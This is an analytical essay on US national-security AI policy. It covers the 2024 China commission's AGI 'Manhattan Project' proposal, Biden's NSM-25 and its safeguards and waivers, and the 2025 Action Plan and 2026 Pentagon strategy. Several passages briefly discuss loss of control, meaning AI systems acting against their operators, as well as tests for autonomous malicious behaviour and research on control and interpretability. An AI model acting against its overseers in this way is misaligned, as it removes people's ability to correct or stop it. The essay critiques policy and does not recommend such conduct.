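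The spending figures make that omission more serious. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the commission's policy analysts, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate in the paper puts Chinese spending at up to $98 billion. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The four American companies therefore spent roughly ten times its inflation-adjusted cost in one year without a federal programme, although much of that money pays for ordinary cloud services. A government project would have to be enormous to change the total. More plausibly, it would have to offer things that money alone doesn't buy quickly, such as permits, electricity and protection from spies.

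The commissioners also did not show that other measures would fall short. The same list of ten priorities includes stronger enforcement of export controls and a new office to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. They presented these measures alongside the AGI programme and did not consider whether they alone might preserve the lead. The list does not include an agreement with China on AGI.

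### What they said about losing control

The recommendation does not mention loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. It also does not call for safety testing or measures against theft. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the commission's definition as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the word in the executive summary is "surpass", so the definition is about ability, not a takeover.

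Axios asked how the commissioners had factored in the fear that people could lose control of AGI, and whether they thought it was real. Kuiken answered that most people would rather the US government have this capability than the Chinese government. He said there were "definitely risks along the way" and "we're gonna have to confront those issues". When asked about regulation, Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, said the administration was not "completely allergic" to it, but that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

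Kuiken's answer settles who should hold a controllable AGI, but it doesn't address the possibility that nobody can control it, in which case the builder's nationality matters much less. If someone else is about to build AGI whatever Washington does, it is reasonable to argue that an accountable government should build it first, because it may be more careful than its rivals. But if China is not racing, the alternative to a crash programme may be AGI some years later, with more time to learn how to control it. The premise that a crash programme is worth its risks therefore depends on the premise that a rival is close to building AGI, and both need evidence that the threat is real.

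### Lovely's criticism

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI and geopolitics, read the report the day it appeared and called that evidence threadbare. He counted only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages that recommend the programme. Lovely found nothing in the report to support Helberg's claim to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

The commission's executive summary supports Lovely. Its findings on Chinese AI cover chips, computing power, models and data, but none concerns AGI. They show that China wants to lead in AI, which is a much weaker claim than that it is pursuing AGI. A government can want the world's largest AI industry, with a model in every factory, without having a programme to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task.

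His own evidence about China is less convincing. He relied partly on the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, which set a target of one trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030. Lovely took this as a sign of normal industrial ambition because it was only a little above market forecasts, but he left out the plan's target for related industries, which was ten times as large. A public document from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most governments' views of the technology. Lovely conceded that official statements should be read with some skepticism, and he did not claim to know that China was *not* racing. He argued, correctly, that the commissioners had not shown that it was.

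He also found that the commissioners wrote several times of "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and in one place described OpenAI as a model, although it is a company. These mistakes are embarrassing in a document that calls for a national mobilisation around AI, and they suggest that no specialist checked the draft. But they have little bearing on the commissioners' conclusion that AGI would upset the balance of power.

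Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply is what Kuiken told Axios after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model close to the best American ones, in January 2025. Kuiken said he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. On a podcast, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, he said that members of Congress deal with the most immediate dangers, which he called the alligators closest to the boat, while the commission looks further ahead.

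This is a serious answer, because secret programmes exist and a country that insists on proof may get it too late. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people in Washington, but it was evidence that Chinese engineers could build a capable model with fewer resources, not that Beijing had an AGI programme.

No evidence could count against Kuiken's rule, because both signs of a Chinese race and the absence of signs would support an American one. A policy that rests on such a rule has to add little risk of its own. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that China is secretly racing and would otherwise win, that an American crash programme would halve that chance, and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of an AGI. The programme then removes 5 percentage points of risk, and it leaves the country worse off if the hurry adds more than 5 points to the chance of losing control. If the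 chance of a Chinese race and victory were 60 per cent, the programme could add up to 30 points without increasing the total risk. The case for safety therefore has to be more careful when the evidence about the rival is weaker, but the commissioners offered neither strong evidence of a Chinese race nor a careful argument that their programme would be safe.

Their ten key recommendations also left out an inexpensive first step, which was to have the intelligence agencies look for a Chinese AGI programme. The tenth would have the director of national intelligence assess, within 180 days, how well the agencies can spot Chinese preparations for war, including stocks of crude oil and coal. Leland Miller, another commissioner, told ChinaTalk that the annual report is fundamentally a research document and that staff often push back when they think the evidence won't support a claim. The AGI proposal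 looks like an exception to that practice.

### The original Manhattan Project

The commissioners did not define "Manhattan Project-like". Kuiken explained the comparison in terms of procurement, saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were both "contracts with industry". That is largely accurate. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. But the Army directed the effort, the government owned the plants and everything they made, and no company could sell a bomb to anyone else, whereas AI companies sell their models to the public. The word "acquiring" leaves open whether the government would own the AGI, rent it or just pay for its development.

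The wartime project is also a test of the argument from a rival, because historians now know what the rival was doing.

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can be split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter's evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Szilard and Einstein had no proof of a bomb programme, so Kuiken could fairly cite them as people who were right to act without waiting for intelligence reports.

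The German army began a uranium project in 1939. By the middle of 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to modest research on reactors. The Americans didn't know this, and built up their own project as the German one was fading. Their fear of a German bomb ended in stages. An American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for German nuclear work. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

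The first American test took place on 16 July 1945, eight months after Goudsmit's discovery and ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a scientist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, had left in late 1944 because his reason for working on the bomb was gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan was still on, and many officials hoped the bomb would shorten it. The government had spent close to $2 billion and would have to account for it to Congress. Physicists wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, had regarded the Soviet Union as the real opponent almost from the beginning.

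This history both supports and weakens the defensive-necessity argument. The premise of a German threat was reasonable in 1939, and a government that ignored it would have risked its survival. By 1942 the premise was largely false, but the project continued even after the Americans found this out. The China commission proposed no way to stop an AGI programme if China turned out not to be racing. Congress could, for instance, have made each year's funding depend on a new intelligence finding about China.

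Lovely thought a second precedent, the missile gap, was closer. In the late 1950s, American politicians and officials warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Their warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. The Soviet Union actually had four such missiles when the United States had dozens. The German bomb, the precedent the commissioners chose, was also partly a false alarm, which weakens the objection that Lovely chose a false alarm to make his case.

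The Manhattan Project's scientists examined a danger with no counterpart in the commission's text. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and later calculations supported his conclusion. The scientists had a theory good enough to answer the question before the test, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether an AGI would stay under control.

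Finally, the American lead lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with the help of designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. American AI seems to leak more easily than the bomb designs did. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its companies extracted from American models. Without very strong protection against copying, a programme to be first might mainly benefit the country in second place. Whether such a race would also provoke China into speeding up its own work is a further question, which is central to the critics' case.

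### Congress, and the Genesis Mission

News coverage sometimes made the proposal sound further along than it was. *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* (Valverde, 2024) reported that Congress was considering such a large programme, when an advisory body had only asked Congress to consider it.

Congress did not set up a Manhattan Project for AGI in the year that followed. The closest it came was a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The provision required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, whose tasks include studying AGI and how the armed forces should respond to it.

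Other recommendations on the commission's 2024 list became policy. The second was to end duty-free entry for low-value parcels. Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025, and Congress voted that summer to repeal it for all countries from 2027. The same defence act wrote limits on American investment in Chinese technology into law. Congress was evidently willing to take the commission's advice on trade and investment, so its inaction on AGI was not simply a result of ignoring the whole report.

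On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He put the Energy Department in charge, which runs the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, both sites of the original project. The order required the department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, train scientific AI models there, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

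The Genesis Mission differs from the commission's proposal in that it applies AI to science and does not have AGI as its goal. Trump justified it partly by a "race for global technology dominance", so it belongs with the arguments for leading. But its scientific results, such as a better way to find battery materials, would be worth having even if China had no AI, whereas the case for a crash programme to acquire AGI depends mostly on there being a rival.

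### The commission's later reports

The commission moved the AGI programme from the top of its list after a year. In USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which all 12 members again approved, the introduction groups AI with quantum computing as "over-the-horizon technologies" that could strengthen China's armed forces and spies. The top recommendation was now a single federal body for economic statecraft, as The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported. The body would bring together export controls, sanctions and similar tools. Turnover on the panel explains little of the change, because eight of the 12 members, including Kuiken, had also served in 2024.

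The commissioners later applied the reasoning behind the AGI proposal to quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that they called for a large quantum initiative because, they argued, whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy. They preferred trade measures for machines that act in the physical world, such as humanoid robots and drones. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, lists investigations into the dumping of Chinese robots, American leadership on standards, and wider export controls.

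In March 2026 Luong, one of the commission's own analysts, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but contrasted it with the Chinese term that is often translated the same way. According to Luong, Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI without equating it with human intelligence, and the goals attached to it are developmental, such as more productive factories. China seeks leadership through cheap open models, their wide use and the industrial data this generates, rather than through "a single breakthrough model". Luong left open whether Beijing prefers this approach or was forced into it by a shortage of chips. Either way, an American AGI programme would be an odd response, since the United States could reach AGI first and still lose the world's factories and software developers to Chinese models.

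Kuiken's priorities had shifted as well. In August 2026, as vice chair, he told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation. The commission had just warned that American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet's training material, while China was systematically gathering business and machine data that web crawlers can't reach. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) retold the story, with some hostility, in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

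The list of November 2026 has 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes three main proposals on AI and data:

- Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) would need independent security reviews and time-limited permission before use in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data.
- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not take manufacturing capacity that American customers need.
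- An "American Data Initiative" would coordinate the federal government's data.

Radio Free Asia's account does not mention AGI. As a news summary, it may have left out a minor item further down the list, but a renewed call for a Manhattan Project would have been hard to omit. The commissioners may have changed their minds or felt they had already given that advice.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report, published the same month, contains a newer version of the argument that America must build because China has built. The committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price customers want. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The threat in this version is dependence on a rival's product, and the committee could point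 to customers already using it. The remedy is a good, cheap model that businesses will choose, which does not require AGI.

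## The case for leading with safeguards: the October 2024 National Security Memorandum

Biden signed NSM-25 less than a month before the China commission published its call for an AGI programme. Like the commission, he wanted the United States to stay ahead, but he limited how its own agencies could use AI, and his officials argued that the limits would help. According to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, officials modelled the memorandum on early Cold War strategy papers such as NSC-68. That 1950 paper recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms, though Biden proposed nothing of that kind.

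### The fear of falling behind

In the memorandum's opening section, Biden warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not act with "responsible speed" to use AI. In the same sentence, he wrote that the government must also ensure that American AI is safe and trustworthy, so he treated careless development as another way to fall behind.

In section 3.1 he wrote that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support. Spending in 2025 did not match this forecast. Even on the highest estimate that Luong cites, China spent less than a third of what four American companies did.

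In section 3.2, on theft, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals. US intelligence agencies use that phrase for a probability of 95 to 99 per cent, though he did not say whether he meant it that way. He gave officials 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and 180 days to list the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum, Janet Egan pointed out that a lead in computing power is worthless if a rival can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The threat of theft is the least speculative part of Biden's case, but it is a reason to guard models well and does little to show that the country should build them faster.

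In all three passages, the harm Biden feared was that the United States would lose its lead. He described no attack that only AI could stop. In the public text, he did not claim that defence requires autonomous systems, and he did not mention AGI, writing only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". He discussed autonomy as a danger to test for and as a subject for international norms. He did not name China, though his officials did when they briefed reporters.

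In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), the speech that launched the memorandum, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was at least as worried about adoption. He said the United States could have the best models and still lose if its rivals put theirs to use sooner. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that if American labs are only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Pentagon is five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, then the lead "doesn’t amount to much".

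Scharre's comparison leaves out how long the Chinese army takes to adopt AI. Suppose American labs lead by two years and the Pentagon takes seven years to adopt what they make. If the Chinese army also takes seven years, American forces keep the two-year lead, but if it takes four, American forces are a year behind. Sullivan gave no estimate for China, so his claim that American adoption was dangerously slow was only half supported.

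The premise that a lead in frontier models would remedy the threat also had a gap. In a CSET collection of reactions (2024), Sam Bresnick noted that Biden had not specified any military applications that the most advanced models would make possible. The likely ones, in logistics and decision-making, were largely unproven. The memorandum also leaves out drones and the smaller models that can run on them. Bill Drexel of CNAS told Just Security (2024) that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with frontier models. A lead in these models might therefore have given the United States less military advantage than Biden assumed.

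Sullivan acknowledged how little anyone knew about AI's future. Some experts he had consulted expected its abilities to grow exponentially within the decade, while others thought progress had stalled or soon would. He concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. Preparing this way is a form of insurance, and it fitted the evidence of 2024 better than racing toward a single goal would have.

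### The classified annex

A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Outsiders do not know whether it describes weapons a rival has or research it is doing, how confident the agencies were, or whether the proposed countermeasures use AI.

The annex may contain an argument that is missing from the public text, that some attacks are too fast for people to respond to and call for an autonomous defence. Nobody outside government can tell whether Biden made that argument.

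The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the remedy. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, described the use of AI in national security as a "double black box" in comments to Just Security. The algorithms are hard to understand, and the agencies use them in secret operations.

### Limits on the government's own use

Biden required military use of AI to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control". One official told CSIS that commanders are accountable for what their organisations do whether or not AI plays an important role. Like the 2021 commission's view of accountability, this does not rule out machines that act alone.

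The specific limits are in a companion document released the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibits nine uses of AI. Most concern surveillance, discrimination or immigration, and two concern the use of force.

- **Nuclear weapons.** Agencies may not use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
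- **Casualty estimates.** Agencies may not use AI to estimate civilian harm before a strike unless they have tested the system rigorously for that use, and trained staff who are responsible for the estimates oversee it.

The nuclear rule covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch order. A warning system that reported incoming missiles to the president without an officer's review would probably break the rule, but software that helped the officer check the report would not. The rule on casualty estimates allows AI on conditions: an air force planner, for example, could let software count the people in a building from drone footage, provided the software had passed its tests and a trained person took responsibility for the count.

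The Framework does not prohibit any autonomous weapon. It leaves AI in such weapons to Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and its successors. When a reporter asked whether the United States would consider a ban, White House officials pointed to the Framework, the directive and a voluntary declaration on military AI that about 60 countries had joined.

The Framework places a larger group of uses, which it calls "high impact", below the prohibited ones. A use is high impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, for example, safety, civil rights or national security. Examples include identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist.

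The White House's list of high-impact AI uses includes malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in risky ways, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. The White House did not claim that the country needed such cyber weapons, but it did not prohibit them either, so an agency that followed the required safeguards could use them.

For high-impact uses, the Framework requires an assessment that comes close to testing the defensive-necessity argument for each system. An agency could not meet the Framework's requirements just by pointing out that China has a similar system. It should show that the AI is better suited to the task than the alternatives, and it should not use the AI if the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. The agency must also test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against their trusting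 it too much, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

### Voluntary tests for the companies

Biden was much less strict about how companies develop AI. He made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for testing frontier models. Within 180 days it was to seek tests of at least two models before their public release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The testers would find out whether a model could

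- help with cyber attacks,
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons,
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or
- automate the building and release of other models that can do these things.

The last two items are the closest Biden came to addressing the fear of losing control. He also defined AI safety to include protection against the "unintended behavior" of models, which the China commission's recommendation does not mention. But a company could refuse the tests. If a model did badly, the institute would share the results and suggest remedies, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop the release. The institute was also short of money and staff, as Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET noted, although Biden had made it fully or partly responsible for eight tasks due in the following year.

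When a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' commitments binding, an official answered that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments. The safeguards were therefore strongest for agencies' use of AI, while Biden's main argument was about leading in it. If the greatest danger comes from companies developing very capable models too fast, rules about how a spy agency uses the finished models do little to reduce it. Biden acknowledged the cost premise more openly than the China commission did a few weeks later, but he relied mostly on companies' goodwill to keep development safe.

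In the memorandum, Biden showed some awareness that a rival might misread American precautions. It required officials planning classified tests of what AI could contribute to biological and chemical weapons to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons research.

### The waiver

Biden ordered agencies to create waivers for high-impact AI that balance the safeguards against the need to use AI for "critical agency missions and operations". Under the Framework, each agency's chief AI officer decides. The officer must first assess the particular system and its setting in writing, and may then set aside one or more of the required practices if following them would

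- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety,
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or
- do "exceptionally grave damage to national security".

The government also uses the phrase "exceptionally grave damage" to decide which documents are top secret, so officials have long experience with it. "Unacceptable impediment" is much looser, and it is the phrase that most easily lets necessity override a safeguard. Suppose an intelligence agency has software that flags employees as possible foreign spies, which counts as high impact. A realistic test would take five months, and someone is leaking secrets now. The chief AI officer could waive the test, and might well be right to. But an officer who merely thought five months was too long to wait while China moved ahead could try to use the same words, because the rule does not require evidence of a particular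 threat.

The White House restricted the power to grant waivers. A waiver lasts at most a year, and the chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must inform the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Departments must publish the number of waivers each year. A waiver applies only to the required practices, so no chief AI officer could use it to take people out of nuclear decisions.

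The weakness is that the officer who grants waivers must consult civil liberties staff or other relevant officials but does not need their consent, or approval from anyone outside the agency. There is no stated limit on how often a waiver can be renewed. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency and removing barriers to its use, and a five-month test is such a barrier. Deeks recommended a high bar for waivers and a joint review of high-impact operations by several agencies, led by the National Security Council. That would have given people who did not need the system themselves a part in the decision.

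There is little public evidence of how officials used waivers. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) says the department had no waivers and was not planning to issue any for the time being. But that statement concerned the parallel rules for civilian uses of AI, where the pressure to override a safeguard is probably lower.

### Whether safeguards speed adoption

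Sullivan denied that safety and speed conflict. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution", so officials are slow to try a system they do not trust. He compared AI with the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster by giving people more confidence in the trains and making equipment compatible.

Of the two arguments, the one about clear rules is easier to defend. An official told reporters that agencies experiment less when they do not know what law and policy allow. CSIS added a reason Sullivan had not mentioned, which is that staff in large bureaucracies fear for their careers if they break a rule they have never heard of. A list of permitted and prohibited uses removes that fear. A very permissive list would remove it just as well, so the argument supports clear rules but is little help in deciding how strict they should be.

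The other argument is that testing makes AI systems trustworthy, and that agencies will not adopt AI at all unless they trust it to be reliable. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that national security agencies have an understandably low tolerance for the faults of current models, and that enemies will try to attack the models these agencies use.

Testing saves time only if an agency would otherwise have hesitated for longer than the test takes. If a cautious agency would have argued about a tool for 18 months, a five-month test that settles the matter saves 13 months. If an eager agency would have put the tool into service after one month, the same test delays it by four. Sullivan's argument therefore doesn't hold for eager agencies, which are the most likely to field something that doesn't work. The existence of a waiver process also implies that safeguards sometimes slow agencies down, since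 they would otherwise have no need for waivers.

The railway comparison has another problem. When Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers in 1893, the law applied to all competing interstate railways, so none of them lost business to a rival that saved money by going without. Sullivan said that America's rivals were unlikely to be bound by the same principles. He could still argue that safeguards benefit the country that adopts them, but not that every country would have to adopt them.

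### Too many rules, or too few

Some critics thought that Biden had been too cautious. In *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Brandon Pugh, a policy director at the R Street Institute, worried mainly that China "will not respect U.S. limitations or guardrails". He supported responsible use but wanted the government to keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, in case they ruled out something valuable. In GZERO Media's *Can the US defense industry harness AI power while mitigating risks?*, the policy analyst Dean Ball found the memorandum fairly comprehensive but feared that Biden's wider efforts to rein in AI would slow its adoption by businesses. The Air Force Times reported that Matt Steckman, an executive at the weapons company Anduril, which stood to gain from a less cautious policy, told a conference that he "would go way, way further".

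Pugh's point about China is probably right, but it does not show that a safeguard puts the United States at a disadvantage. If testing stops the army from buying software that mistakes ambulances for rocket launchers, China would gain no advantage by buying such software. The point does apply when a rule delays a system that works. None of these critics named such a case, which is understandable on the day after publication, but without one the size of any disadvantage is unknown.

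Civil liberties lawyers thought the rules left too much to the agencies' discretion. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union both told Just Security that the prohibitions were too narrow. An agency may not use AI to track people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech, but an agency that wants to watch a protester can usually find an additional reason to do so. Toomey also objected that people whom an AI system wrongly flags would have no right to learn of it or to seek redress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, compared the waiver process to agencies "grading" their own homework.

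Deeks noted that the memorandum does not require any report to Congress, but the Framework partly fills this gap. It requires civil liberties and privacy officers to describe every waiver in their annual reports under a 2007 law, which go to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog. Patel knew of this provision and was not reassured, because such reports had often contained little detail. Agencies could also leave things out to protect their sources and methods. The critics were right that no outsider could stop a waiver, and Congress would learn of one only after the agency had granted it.

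Both groups of critics were predicting how officials would behave, and the rules were not in force long enough to test those predictions. Agencies had until April 2025 to start following the required practices. In June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, blaming earlier administrations for what the White House called "undue bureaucracy".

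## The case for dominance: the 2025 AI Action Plan and the orders of 2026

Biden tied his case for American leadership to rules on how agencies could use AI. Trump's officials raised the goal to dominance and attached fewer conditions. In the Action Plan of July 2025, the White House announced a race for "global dominance" in AI and opened with Trump's view that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The Pentagon and the president turned that goal into orders in January and June 2026.

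### Dominance as a goal

A government seeks defence when it wants to prevent a particular harm, and dominance when it wants to be so far ahead that nobody can contest its position. If China froze all its AI work tomorrow, an American power company would still have to repair the software that Chinese hackers can already break into, but its defensive work would end once it had made those repairs. A government that wanted dominance would have no such stopping point, because it could always widen its lead.

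Dominance can still serve defence. The United States has promised to defend Japan, which is much closer to China than to California, and a defender fighting that far from home may need better forces than the attacker to fight on equal terms. A government that cannot foresee the next attack may also think that general superiority is the safest protection. Either argument would connect dominance to safety, but the AI Action Plan makes neither.

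The 2025 AI Action Plan opens by arguing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". An ecosystem here means the chips, models and applications, and the businesses that use them. The economic claim is plausible, because a company that has built its products on American chips and models will probably keep buying them. The military claim needs a further argument, which the plan leaves out. The European GSM standard for mobile phones spread across most of the world in the 1990s and made Nokia and Ericsson rich without making Europe a stronger military power.

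The AI Action Plan also says that America must win the AI race as it won the space race, which is an awkward precedent. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, and the United States won by landing people on the Moon in 1969. During the same years the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range nuclear missiles, so the victory brought the United States prestige but not dominance. The space race also had a finishing line in the Moon landing, while AI has no obvious equivalent unless it is AGI, which the plan does not mention.

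Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the goal as supremacy in a race with China, but the plan's introduction names no opponent. Later passages discuss China's fast-growing electricity grid, censorship in its AI models and its influence in international bodies. The White House did not claim in any of them that China has, or will soon have, an AI weapon that endangers the United States. It wrote most fully about a commercial and political danger, which is that allies who cannot get American AI will turn to rivals and come to depend on them.

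The sentence on the armed forces has a similar gap. The White House wrote that they must "aggressively adopt" AI if the country is to maintain its military preeminence, but did not say whether the country would be in danger if it were strong but not preeminent. The measures listed under that heading are milder than "aggressively" suggests. None is a request for autonomous weapons, and they include staff training, a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

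### The defensive part of the plan

The plan has 30 policy headings. Eight deal mainly with protection against theft, attack, misuse or breakdown, and three with keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals. The other 19 are about growth, research, adoption and exports, from faster permits for data centres to training for electricians. By this rough count, about a quarter of the plan is defensive, and most of that quarter is ordinary precautions. For instance, the White House wanted federally funded laboratories to guard against engineered pathogens by buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and check who their customers are, which a country could require without having any AI.

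Only one of the eight headings, on critical infrastructure, offers AI itself as the defence. There the Action Plan says that AI systems "can be excellent defensive tools" and that companies which keep adopting them can stay ahead of new cyber threats. This resembles the 2021 commission's case for fielding AI but is more modest, since the plan does not claim that people are too slow to respond or that nothing else would work. Like the commission's report, the plan warns that attackers can target the AI itself, and it calls for systems that raise an alarm when their own performance shifts.

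The plan states its threat premise most clearly in its passage on testing. The White House wrote that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and that because America leads, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". This is a good reason to test American models and prepare for what they can do. It also implies that America's lead is short. If rivals will soon have what American companies have now, the lead gives America some warning time but falls well short of unchallenged dominance.

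The plan also contains two conflicting ideas of dominance: having the most users and having abilities that rivals lack. The White House encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models because these could become global standards. A popular open model gains users everywhere, including in China, and gives them all its abilities. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation". An official deciding whether a very capable model should be open would find support in the plan for either answer.

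### Systems that nobody fully understands

The 2025 AI Action Plan acknowledges that frontier systems are "poorly understood". Its main concern is that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to predict what the model will do next. To address this, the plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack.

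The 2025 AI Action Plan presents safety research as a route to greater use of AI, since breakthroughs would allow the country to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes work. Tying the research to military advantage makes it harder for an official who cares only about winning to dismiss it. But the plan does not require the breakthroughs before AI is put to risky uses. It directs the Pentagon to list workflows to automate and, once one has been automated successfully, to try to switch to the AI version permanently and as quickly as practicable. If the software later fails, staff who no longer do the job by hand will be slow to resume it.

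Two other recommendations could supply evidence that earlier documents lacked. The first is for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI, and to adjust their own efforts accordingly. This would provide an estimate of China's adoption, which Sullivan did not give when he warned in 2024 that American adoption was too slow. The second is to prioritize gathering intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. This inexpensive step, missing from the China commission's ten main recommendations, could reveal whether anyone in Beijing is racing to AGI.

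It is odd that the White House declared a race before asking the agencies to assess its rivals' progress. Still, a comparison that can change policy is better than Kuiken's rule of assuming the worst. In principle, it could show that American forces are far enough ahead to slow down and test more. The plan does not provide for that result, and a government that wants the widest possible lead would have little reason to act on it.

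### The January 2026 strategy and "imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth applied the goal to the armed forces in a six-page AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins" he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the aims people intended it to have. This is an explicit cost premise, and it is blunter because Hegseth tells commanders they "must accept" it.

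Hegseth said much less about the threat. He also issued a classified annex, but the public text names no rival country and describes no attack. In it, he wrote of an "AI arms race" and claimed that American forces already lead their adversaries in using AI. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promised to "extend our lead". In his speech launching the strategy, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy*, he said potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race" while the Pentagon ran a "peacetime science fair". Both claims could be true if the American lead is shrinking fast, but he gave no figures. The size of the lead matters because a country that is comfortably ahead has more time for testing than one that is behind.

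*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an INSS paper by National Defense University researchers, presents the strategy as deliberately merging military modernisation with economic and geopolitical aims. That may explain why the threat is so vague, since a policy with several purposes doesn't need a precisely defined enemy.

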